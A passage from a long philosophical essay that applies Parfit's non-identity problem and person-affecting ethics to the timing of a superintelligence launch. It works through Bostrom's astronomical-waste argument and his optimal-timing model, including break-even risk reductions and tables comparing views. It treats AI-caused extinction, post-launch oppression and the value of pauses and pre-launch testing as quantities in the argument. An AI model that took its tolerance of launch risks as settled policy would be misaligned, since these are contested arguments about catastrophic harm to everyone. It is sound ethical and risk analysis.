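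Parfit compares two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that causes a disability in the child, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who plan to conceive for an untreatable condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either programme would mean that 1,000 children a year were born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, who could have been cured, while cancelling the tests before conception would be worse for no one, because parents who waited would have had different children. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. He sees no reason to give priority to the children who could have been cured, because they would be no worse off than the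 other disabled children.

He proposes a principle called *Q* for such cases. If two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, even if they are different people.

On Q, the death of the girl in 2039 counts against the delay after all, if the same number of people are born either way. The 13.5 million early deaths estimated earlier among children born from 2035 to 2039 then count in full, and add about 19 billion years of life to the loss. If one in a hundred of the 1.1 billion children born before 2035 also died during the delay, the added loss would rise to about 34 billion years, or 8 per cent of what group 1 loses. Q therefore makes the total loss somewhat larger, but most of it still falls on people alive now.

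One could agree with Parfit about the medical example and still think that a living person's death matters more than an equal loss to someone not yet conceived, because none of the children in the example have been conceived when the choice is made.

### Rights and minimum standards

Some philosophers argue instead that an act can wrong someone without making that person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case by Gregory Kavka in which a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would never have existed without the contract, but the couple seem to violate its right not to be a slave. David Velleman thinks children also have a right to be born into good enough circumstances.

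Parfit doubts that rights can solve the whole problem. He describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit says that if the man had a right to a better start in life, he could waive it. Velleman answers that being glad to exist does not waive the right.

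Other philosophers set a minimum standard for a decent life and say that a child born below it is harmed or wronged, even if the child's life is worth living. They have to say where the standard lies, and a high one has implications that are hard to believe. If any child of an enslaved couple would also be a slave, a right not to be born into slavery seems to imply that the couple would wrong their child by having one. Similarly, if a decent life had to last for centuries, every parent today would be wronging their children.

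A five-year delay would therefore breach few such standards. The children of 2036 would have medicine at least as good as today's, and those who survived until 2040 would get all of AI's benefits. Parfit makes a similar point about Lesser Depletion, where later people live much better than we do. He thinks no plausible theory would give them a right to even better lives. But the regime that followed a rushed launch might well breach a minimum standard if it denied people basic freedoms. This approach would then count later people's complaints about haste while adding almost nothing to the case against delay.

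Elizabeth Harman's account gives a less clear answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks an act harms someone if it causes pain, disease, disability or death, even if it leaves that person no worse off. A slowdown might then harm every child who was born because of it and fell ill before the treatments arrived. But nearly everyone falls ill at some point, so creating almost anyone would harm them in this sense. Such harm therefore can't usually be enough to make an act wrong. It is also debatable whether the slowdown causes the illness or merely fails to prevent it.

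### Future people, whoever they are

In *Voices from another world* (2007), the philosopher Caspar Hare tries to preserve the idea that an act can be worse for someone even when it changes who is born. He appeals to what is good for people under a description, rather than as particular individuals, which philosophers call *de dicto* goodness. A couple's first child may be Ann if they conceive now and Ben if they wait. If Ann would be ill and Ben healthy, conceiving now is worse for "the couple's first child", although it is not worse for Ann. On this view, the delay to AI is worse for "the children of 2036", whoever they turn out to be, much as it is on the counterpart view.

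Parfit had already considered this way of speaking and thought it used a phrase in two senses. Parents can make things better for "their child" by helping the child they have or by having a different child instead. He compares this to a general who always makes his side the winning side, which doesn't show military skill if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Parfit accepts that having a different child can make the outcome better, but says we need a new principle to explain this, because ordinary concern for a particular child doesn't.

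Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, gives an argument that may supply one. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes its example of a rescuer who can row left and save one person in three hours, or row right and save another in two and a half. As far as the rescuer knows, each person is equally likely to be on either side, so rowing right gives both a better prospect. Hare applies the same reasoning to the non-identity problem. If a possible person is as likely to be born in Early as in Late, that person's prospects are better in Early, where the treatments come sooner, as long as the risk of catastrophe is the same.

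This seems a better answer to Parfit, because it appeals to the interests of particular people and not just to a description they happen to fit. But the people waiting for the boat already exist and need help, while a possible person who is never born misses nothing. The implications of Hare's reasoning also depend on whether a higher chance of being born improves someone's prospects. If it does, extinction is terrible for every possible person, and the reasoning leads close to the total view. Otherwise, it applies only to how well people live if they are born.

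### Accepting the conclusion

David Heyd and David Boonin accept that choices like Depletion do not wrong later people. Heyd thinks we can't compare existing with never existing, so he accepts this even when their lives would be miserable. In his view, such a choice falls outside ordinary ethics and is neither permissible nor wrong. Boonin limits the claim to lives worth living. He suggests Depletion looks wrong only because we confuse it with the usual case, in which people who live badly are worse off than they could have been.

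The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think Depletion is wrong. This weakens Boonin's explanation but does not refute his position, since a false moral belief can survive careful thought. Heyd notes that many choices that affect who is born also harm other people. If someone buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child, the glass may still injure a neighbour's child.

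If we accept the conclusion, the losses from delay fall only on people alive now and a small number of children, as Bostrom says in his footnote. But anyone who uses it to dismiss the losses of children born during a slowdown must also accept that later generations would have no complaint against a rushed launch that led to a thousand years of oppression, so long as their lives were worth living.

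### From better lives to more lives

Anyone who rejects that conclusion gives weight to later generations, which counts against haste far more than against delay. The delay causes losses for later generations only until 2040, whereas a bad launch could affect people for as long as humanity lasts. Suppose a bad launch made life a tenth worse for ten billion people at a time. Over 10,000 years, the loss would equal ten trillion good years. On Q, reducing the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth 100 billion years. That is about three times the 34 billion that later people lose from the delay, but only about a fifth of the delay's total loss, which includes groups 1 and 2. If the bad future lasted a million years, the same reduction would be worth about twenty times that total.

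This covers only existential catastrophes that humanity survives. If everyone dies, no later people exist to have a lower quality of life, and Q doesn't apply because the two outcomes contain different numbers of people. Parfit knew that Q didn't cover cases where the numbers differ, and he wanted a wider principle, which he called *Theory X*, that would.

Accepting Q, however, makes it difficult to remain neutral about extinction. Compare extinction with two futures in which humanity survives, one where everyone has a mediocre life and one where the same number of people have excellent lives. Q implies that the excellent future is better than the mediocre one. If neutrality means that extinction is exactly as good as each of them, then they must be exactly as good as each other, which contradicts Q. So someone who accepts Q has to say that extinction is worse than the excellent future or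 better than the mediocre one. If extinction is worse because of all the good lives that are lost, then the stakes are again astronomical.

One way to resist this is to say that extinction and survival can't be compared precisely, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Another is to ask what people ought to do instead of which outcome is better. Pummer thinks we can be required to bring about lives with less suffering in place of lives with more, even when different people would live them. But he thinks the happiness in a life permits us to create it without requiring us to. On his view, the quality of later lives can count against a rushed launch, but their happiness doesn't create a duty to prevent extinction.

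In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that the option with the best effects on the far future could be the best one without being obligatory, even if the amount of value at stake is enormous. One of his reasons comes from a case by T. M. Scanlon, in which Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers would miss the match, even if their total enjoyment would make leaving him there the better outcome. Mogensen's other reason is that, because of the non-identity problem, raising the average welfare of future people doesn't raise the welfare of anyone in particular. Someone who agreed with him could accept that a safer future would be better and still deny that people now alive must give up centuries of life to bring it about.

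## The person-affecting section of the astronomical waste argument

In section IV of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what a person-affecting utilitarian, who leaves almost all future people out of the calculation, should do about progress and existential risk. He argues in earlier sections that a total utilitarian should always put safety first, but for a person-affecting utilitarian the answer depends on how long people alive today might live.

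### The argument in seven premises

Bostrom writes the section as continuous prose, but it can be set out as premises:

1. Human extinction is bad only because it makes past or present people's lives worse.
2. If nobody now alive will live long enough to use much of the wealth of space, extinction would cost each of about six billion people an average of 40 years.
3. That loss is roughly as large as other human tragedies, such as poverty, hunger and disease.
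4. There is at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to share in the wealth of space.
5. Extra years of life and greater mental powers do not lose value steeply as a person gets more of them.
6. A chance of a good is worth the good's value multiplied by its probability, however small the probability.
7. People now alive will probably survive long enough only if advanced technology arrives soon.

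The first three premises cover the case in which nobody alive today lives to see the stars settled. Extinction would then mean the loss of 240 billion years of life. A person-affecting utilitarian should think it very important to prevent this, but she might do more good by fighting disease, depending on her opportunities. Delay would also deprive her contemporaries of little, because the benefits would have arrived after their deaths anyway.

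The other four premises give a different result. A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years has an expected value of ten million years, 250,000 times the 40 years in the first case. This chance then makes up almost everything that people alive today would lose through extinction, but they would also lose it if they died of old age first. Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and that this should lead her to emphasise speed.

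Once the long life is worth far more than the ordinary years before it, the best policy is the one that gives people the best chance of reaching it. Its exact value then has little effect on the choice, because old age and catastrophe would deprive someone of the same long life, and doubling its value doubles both losses. The premises about value therefore need to establish only that the long life is worth far more than 40 ordinary years.

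### The price of 40 years

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated the cost of saving lives in the first case. He started with 7.6 billion people, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. By this rough method, if everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average and humanity would lose 247 billion years, close to Bostrom's total.

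Lewis then assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and that spending a billion dollars every year would reduce it to 0.99 per cent. On these assumptions, one year's spending saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation. His model, which uses ranges for the uncertain quantities, gives a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. The best global health programmes save a year of life for less, but health services in rich countries pay more.

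This supports Bostrom's claim that existential risk would be one important cause among several. But the estimate is sensitive to its inputs, and Lewis says a tenfold change in the risk would change the result by the same factor. AI researchers now give much higher figures. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey from December 2024 in which their median answer was a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If the risk of extinction this century were 10 per cent and money reduced it in the same proportion, the mean cost would be about $900. Preventing extinction could then compete with good health programmes even if nobody lived beyond a normal lifespan.

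Lewis mentions very long lives as a possible further benefit but doesn't count them. If everyone alive had a one in ten chance of living 1,400 more years, each person would lose about 170 years on average to extinction, instead of 32.5. That change alone would reduce his original estimate of $9,200 to about $1,800.

### How likely is it that people alive now will benefit?

In 2003, Bostrom had two reasons for putting the chance at 1 per cent or more. First, several prominent technologists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, thought the necessary breakthroughs fairly likely within decades. Second, technological forecasts have such a poor record that he thought nobody should be more than 99 per cent sure this forecast was wrong. The second reason is weak, because a poor record is also a reason to distrust optimists, and more than a hundred incompatible forecasts can't each have a 1 per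 cent chance of being right.

The first reason is stronger than it was, because large surveys have replaced the opinions of a few futurists. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061, and in 2022 they gave it the same chance by 2059. The date moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024, Portfolio reports. In the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers also gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

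These dates depend heavily on the question asked. In the 2024 survey, the 50 per cent date for machines being able to take over every *occupation* was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Someone who is 38 today would be 54 at the earlier date and 110 at the later one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of such framing effects and notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only about a tenth of those invited to the 2024 survey replied. On the other hand, researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

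None of these researchers was forecasting an end to ageing. For someone alive today to benefit, advanced AI must arrive in time, avoid causing a catastrophe, and lead to treatments that reach that person. If each step has only a 22 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 1 per cent. Many people who accept the survey dates would give higher figures, so 1 per cent now seems cautious for rejuvenation. However, Premise 4 requires more than rejuvenation. At the risk of death Bostrom assumes, a person would have less than a one in a thousand chance of living another 10,000 years, and settling a supercluster would take much longer than that.

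### Small chances of vast gains

A 1 per cent chance of 1,400 more years has an expected value of 14 years, less than the 40 years in the first case. At such low odds, Bostrom's second case works only if the gain is far larger than rejuvenation would bring. He has in mind perhaps billions of subjective years, so his argument has to rely on small chances of enormous gains.

Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. Suppose a pill gives you a one in a billion chance of living for another 100 billion good years and otherwise kills you at once. Its expected value is 100 good years, so premise 6 implies that someone with 40 years left should take it. Hardly anyone would, and refusing doesn't seem like a miscalculation. The same reasoning would let any large enough promise take priority over everything else in a person's life.

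Gustafsson and Kosonen answer in *Prudential Longtermism* that people who depart from expected utility theory expose themselves to money pumps. But someone can refuse the pill and still follow the theory if she thinks the value of a life has an upper limit. If no life could be worth more than a million times her remaining 40 years, a one in a billion chance could never make up for losing them.

The objection is much weaker when the chance is higher. People take a 1 per cent chance of dying in an operation seriously, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a 1 per cent chance of survival as too small to consider. More importantly, with a higher chance the argument no longer needs an enormous lifespan. Once the probability of rejuvenation passes about 3 per cent, 1,400 years are enough to outweigh the 40 years in expectation, and at 50 per cent they are worth 700 years. Someone who thinks AI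 is fairly likely to extend life soon can therefore accept Bostrom's conclusion without relying on tiny probabilities or a billion-year lifespan.

### What death takes away

The most common explanation of why death is bad is the *deprivation account*, which says that death deprives people of good life they would otherwise have had. Epicurus thought death could not harm anyone, since nobody exists to suffer it. If he was right, neither old age nor catastrophe harms people by ending their lives, and the person-affecting case for either speed or safety mostly disappears.

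On the deprivation account, how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise. A woman who dies at 80 in 2037 might lose ten years if nobody ever develops rejuvenation, but she loses about 1,400 if the treatments could have reached her in 2035. Comparing Early with Late requires only that her life would go much better with the extra centuries than without them, though it may seem strange that a technology can make a death so much worse by arriving slightly too late.

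Those centuries could still be worth less per year than the first few decades. Bostrom points out that money soon adds little to most people's welfare, and that Bill Gates does not seem much better off than people with far less. But he argues that future technology may offer new uses for resources, such as extending life and expanding people's minds, and that these uses need not lose value in the same way.

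By 2026, Bostrom allows for some decline in the value of each added year. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He models this with a curve whose steepness comes from health economics. Without any discount for time, the value of a life on this curve rises with its length to the power of 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. A life of a billion years is worth about 300,000 times as much, so even a 1 per cent chance of it would outweigh a 40-year life. This would stop being true only if the power were below about 0.27.

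In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis uses a similar idea to argue that extending life is immoral. He thinks a limited supply of years adds more value when it goes to new lives than when it extends lives already worth living. He adds that if never existing is worse for someone than having a good life, bringing people into existence should take priority. A narrow person-affecting view can reject the argument because nobody misses out by never being created. The argument is harder to reject on wide person-affecting principles because they treat a good life as a benefit to the person who receives it.

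### Changing too much, or too little

Another difficulty for the deprivation account is that a newborn loses more years by dying than a twenty-year-old does, yet many people think the twenty-year-old's death is worse. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan explains this with *time-relative interests*. The strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly their present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. A newborn's mind has few connections to that of the adult it would become, so its present interest in that adult's life is weak.

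The same may be true of a woman of forty and the person she would be in a thousand years. Gustafsson and Kosonen provide a way to calculate the effect, although they apply it to minds running on computers. If a person preserves a share *w* of their psychology from each year to the next, a year that is *n* years away counts for *w*ⁿ of its full value. However long the life lasts, its total value to the person now can't exceed

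*w* / (1 − *w*)

years. If *w* is 99 per cent, an endless life counts for 99 years and the next 40 count for about 33. A 1 per cent chance of an endless life is then worth one year, and premise 5 fails. At even odds, however, it is worth almost 50 years, so the long life still matters more than the ordinary one.

This discount applies only when later years are judged from the present. A 900-year-old would be as closely connected to her coming year as anyone else is to theirs, and dying then would deprive her of just as much. Philosophers also disagree about whether direct connections matter or only an unbroken chain of small changes does. If only the chain matters, every later year could count in full.

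The philosopher Bernard Williams worried that people might change too little. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir of life. She is 342 years old, has been 42 for three centuries, and has become bored and cold. Williams argued that anyone with a fixed character would eventually experience everything that could interest them. If their character changed enough to keep them interested, it would be unclear why they should now look forward to that distant life as their own.

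The philosopher Larry Temkin similarly complains that he has heard rock music so often that it gives him little pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen jokingly advise him to try new music, and people do develop new interests over decades without feeling that they have become someone else. Williams was also arguing against living *forever*, and someone who grew tired of life after several centuries could stop the treatments. If everyone lost interest at 300, a person who died at 75 during the delay would still have missed about 200 good years, after allowing for the risk of dying earlier. Group 1 as a whole would have missed about 64 billion years instead of 434 billion.

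### The full cup

A more direct challenge is that about seventy years of life are enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view because it compares a person to a cup that holds a limited amount of life. He distinguishes it from the *fair innings* view, which says that people who die early have missed their fair share. A fair share would presumably grow if most people lived to 500, but the cup would still be full at about seventy years.

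On the full cup view, Bostrom's first case stays nearly the same, because people with an average age of 38 have about 32 years left before seventy. The second case is much weaker, since neither the 1,400 years nor the billion would add much. The view also favours caution, as Bostrom acknowledges, because old people have little to lose from a delay, while a rushed launch could prevent the young from reaching seventy.

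He replies that people mistake the usual effects of old age for effects of having lived a long time. Later years often bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which would explain why they seem less valuable. If treatments restored people's health and their friends also lived on, most of these reasons would disappear. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If two people are equally healthy and vigorous and have the same plans for next year, it is hard to see why the year should be worth much to the younger and almost nothing to the older.

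Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. This is good evidence that people past seventy still value their lives, even in poor health. It doesn't show how they would feel after several centuries of life, and some answers may reflect a fear of dying more than enjoyment of life.

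The table applies these views to someone aged 35 who would otherwise die at 75. It shows how likely a very long life must be for its expected value to equal that of the remaining 40 years, if each year is as pleasant as one today.

| Assumption | 1,400 more years | A billion more years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 2.9% | 1 in 25 million |
| Value rises with length to the power of 0.74 | 7% | 1 in 300,000 |
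| People keep 99% of their psychology each year, and distant years count for less | 33% | 33% |
| Life loses its value at 300 | 15% | 15% |
| The cup is full at seventy | 100% | 100% |

A 1 per cent chance of a long life outweighs the ordinary years only in the first two rows, and only if that life lasts a billion years. A 50 per cent chance outweighs them on every assumption except the full cup. Better health or greater abilities would lower all the figures, including those for the full cup, because they would also improve the years before seventy.

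### Existing people in the far future

If people now alive might live for centuries, they have self-interested reasons to care about the distant future. Gustafsson and Kosonen call this *prudential longtermism*. It holds for a person if the acts we can choose now affect that person's expected welfare mainly through what happens in the far future, which Gustafsson and Kosonen define as starting 100 years from now. Someone could then care most about the far future without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet.

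They first consider a treatment that stops ageing and keeps a person's yearly risk of death at 0.13 per cent, the rate for Americans aged 30 to 31. A treated person could expect to live about 770 years, with 94 of them in the next century and 675 after it. An untreated person could expect 50 years. If *q* is the probability that the treatment works for this person, most of their expected years lie more than a century away when

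675*q* > 94*q* + 50(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 8 per cent. With Bostrom's lower death rate, 4 per cent would be enough.

This is the weak form of prudential longtermism. The strong form says the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the next century, and Gustafsson and Kosonen define "overwhelmingly more" as 10,000 times more years of life. Stopping ageing gives a ratio of only about seven, even if it is certain to work, because people would still die in accidents. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore turn to *uploading*, which means scanning someone's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. A simulated person could last much longer and also be copied.

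Copies allow one person to have several futures at once, and Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the benefits of these futures add up for that person. If one simulation of you will live happily for four years, adding another that lives happily for one year doesn't seem to make things worse for you. Replacing both with two simulations that each live happily for three years seems better, since you gain two years in one future and lose one in the other. So two three-year lives are better for you than one four-year life, and a vast number of copies could give you a vast amount of welfare.

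This reasoning implies that enough copies of you with lives barely worth living would be better for you than a few with excellent lives, which is the repugnant conclusion applied to a single person. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that result. Someone else could hold that surviving as one happy copy gives you everything you wanted from survival, and that further copies are more like new people. The strong form also requires that simulations can be conscious and that they preserve whatever matters in survival. The weak form doesn't depend on any of these claims, so it is the safer basis for conclusions about delay.

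Prudential longtermism makes a practical difference to decisions that determine whether people live very long lives, such as how much to spend on research into ageing and how fast to develop AI. Most other planning for a long life can wait until people have one ahead of them. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that prudential longtermists would still give priority to preventing existential catastrophe. Compared with ordinary longtermists, though, they would favour faster work on extending life and accept greater existential risks from AI, since rapid progress could bring the treatments in time.

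Very long lives also give existing people a stronger reason for caution. Suppose a rushed launch in 2035 led to a thousand years of oppression. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about half the people who received the treatments at the start would still be alive at the end. Unlike later generations, they would have been better off if the developers had waited, provided they survived the delay.

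## How much safety a year of delay must buy on each view

If people alive today might live for centuries, either a delay or a disaster could deprive them of most of what they stand to gain. These losses can be compared using the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest drop in the probability of catastrophe that would make a year of delay worthwhile on a given view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when existing people should want AI launched, and a small change to his formula gives the answer for the total view.

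### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age, and 1,400 years with it. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. A smaller benefit lowers the limit. If AI raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the launch would be worthwhile only at a risk below 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

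The 97 per cent limit applies only when the alternative is never building advanced AI. Someone who can wait while the risk falls should usually refuse such a gamble today and take a better one later.

### The timing model

To find the best date, Bostrom calculates how many more years an average person can expect to live if the launch happens in *t* years:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

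- *m*₀ is the hazard rate before the launch, meaning the chance per year that a living person dies. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because a constant hazard of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years.
- *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105.

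The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does. E(*t*) is greatest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help and the best time is now.

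By then the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever it was at the start. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
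| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

At a starting risk of 50 per cent, very slow and very fast progress on safety both shorten the wait, as Bostrom points out. Slow progress makes waiting nearly useless, and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The table also shows that the 97 per cent limit is a poor guide to timing. If the risk starts at 97 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait nearly 16 years, until it is below 19 per cent.

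### What one more year must buy

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months. The rest of this worked case is arithmetic based on his model, not a result he reports.

Imagine that developers could launch today at a risk of *p* but are thinking of waiting a year. During that year, a fraction *m*₀ of people die. Each of them had a 1 − *p* chance of a long life, so the delay loses *m*₀(1 − *p*) of all the long lives at stake. In return, everyone gets a year of ordinary life before taking the gamble, which is worth *m*₁, or 1/1,400, of a long life. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than

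*m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

With *p* at 20 per cent, that is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. Setting the slope of E(*t*) to zero gives the same rule.

At first, safety research lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year, just above the break-even rate. After eight months, progress has slowed to just under 2 points a year and the break-even rate has risen slightly to meet it. The exact launch date makes little difference. Launching today gives people 1,120 more years on average, waiting eight months gives them 1,121, and waiting five years gives them 1,094.

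The break-even also depends little on how good the benefit is, because someone who dies of old age before the launch loses the same long life as someone killed in a catastrophe. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left people with ordinary lifespans, the break-even would fall from 1.9 points to 1.4.

### The same launch on the total view

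On the total view, the break-even for a year's delay is about (1 − *p*)/*T*, where *T* is again the length of the future in years. For a future of a billion years, that is 0.00000008 percentage points, about 24 million times smaller than the person-affecting figure.

The best wait is close to (1/*r*) ln(*p*₀*rT*), or about 160 years, by which time the risk would be about one in 100 million. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of *T*, a much shorter future reduces it only moderately. If humanity had a million years ahead of it, the best wait would still be about 94 years. The 160-year figure isn't meant literally, since it assumes that safety research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year until the risk is 20 million times smaller.

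The best wait is much shorter if the world is dangerous without AI. Suppose that other existential risks have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year until the launch, and that a successful launch ends them. A year's delay must then reduce the risk from AI by 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile, and the best wait is about 29 years, when the risk from AI is 0.9 per cent. The total view would favour launching after only eight months only if the yearly chance of destruction from other risks were about 2.4 per cent.

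### How many people die in a year

Bostrom's model uses a constant hazard rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which does not fit his own figure for deaths. His 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts many deaths far too early, because most people alive today will die in old age, which for many of them is decades away. Over five years it implies about 960 million deaths, compared with about 310 million in group 1.

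With the initial death rate *m*₀ at 0.76 per cent a year, the break-even falls to about 0.5 points a year. If that rate stayed constant, the best wait would be about 11 years, but today's people would live an unrealistic 132 more years on average. Their death rate will rise as they age. If it starts at 0.76 per cent and grows by 3.7 per cent a year, their average remaining life stays at 40 years and the best wait is about eight years.

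The 11-year answer suits a decision-maker who always counts whoever is alive at the time, because new births keep the world's death rate low.

| Whose welfare counts | Break-even now, in percentage points a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if 2.5% die each year | 1.9 | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive today, 0.76%, rising as they age | 0.5 | 8 years | 8% |
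| People alive today, 0.76%, never rising | 0.5 | 11 years | 6% |
| Total view, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 0.08 | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Total view, with no other existential risks | 0.00000008 | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |

The correction affects the choice between Early and Late. If the risk fell from 20 to 12 per cent during the five-year delay, about 400 million more people alive today could expect a long life, after subtracting those who die waiting. For people alive today, the delay would break even if it cut the risk by just under three percentage points in total. A person-affecting view can therefore support a five-year slowdown if safety research lowers the risk enough in that time.

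### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several complications to the model, and his formulas show how each one changes the case that began with an eight-month wait. The death rate stays at his figure of 2.5 per cent.

Discounting later years at 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait to about 2.6 years, because it greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that AI might bring but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

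If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best time becomes now, because every year of waiting is a year of the worse life. Bostrom notes that this effect has a limit. However wonderful life becomes, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below

(*m*₀ + ρ) / (*m*₀ + ρ + *r*),

where ρ is the discount rate. Here that comes to 34 per cent. If the risk is higher, even an infinitely good life is worth waiting for, since waiting improves the odds of getting it. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also works in the opposite direction and favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

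Bostrom also uses a curve in which added years decline in value. This makes people more cautious about gambling with their lives and brings the wait in this example back up to about a year. He finds that even substantial risk aversion changes the overall results little. In this example, replacing the death rate with a realistic one matters more than any of these adjustments.

### Where to put the pause

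The basic model assumes that each year of safety research removes the same fraction of the risk. Bostrom thinks research will be most productive just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then test the system itself, rather than only its predecessors, and use it to help with the research. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

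Under these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or years at that point, but it can also involve reaching that point faster. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, developers would normally need five years to build a deployable system, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

This follows from the break-even rule. At a risk of 20 per cent and Bostrom's death rate, a three-month pause must lower the risk by about half a percentage point to break even. If three months with the finished system halved the risk, the pause would lower it by ten points, about twenty times what is needed. But once the risk was down to 5 per cent and falling by only a fiftieth each year, another year would lower it by a tenth of a point. That is too little to justify the wait for people alive today, even at the real death rate, though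 it would be just about enough on the total view with other existential risks of 0.1 per cent a year. The burst of progress is an assumption, and without it there is much less reason to hurry towards the finished system.

Nobody will know exactly how risky the system is, so Bostrom also considers tests. In his model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers test the system each time their research has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

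The wait should also change if the death rate does. More people would die during the wait if weaker AI systems spread biological weapons or led to a major war, and fewer would die if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten.

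Some readers object that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, although he accepts that one could considerably postpone the best date for superintelligence. The objection is fair, because his main results assume that nothing but superintelligence will extend life. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to let existing people benefit from a longer wait, but notes that it has been slow so far.

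A pause can also create dangers, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could do so. For example, research might move to less careful developers or to the military, or faster chips might pile up during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. He worries least about a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, since that pause ends when a rival catches up, and more about government bans, which could become permanent. Any risk a pause adds has to be subtracted from the risk it removes. If a year's pause cut the risk of an accident by three percentage points but added two by handing the lead to someone more reckless, it would reduce the total risk by only one point.

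### The old, the sick and the young

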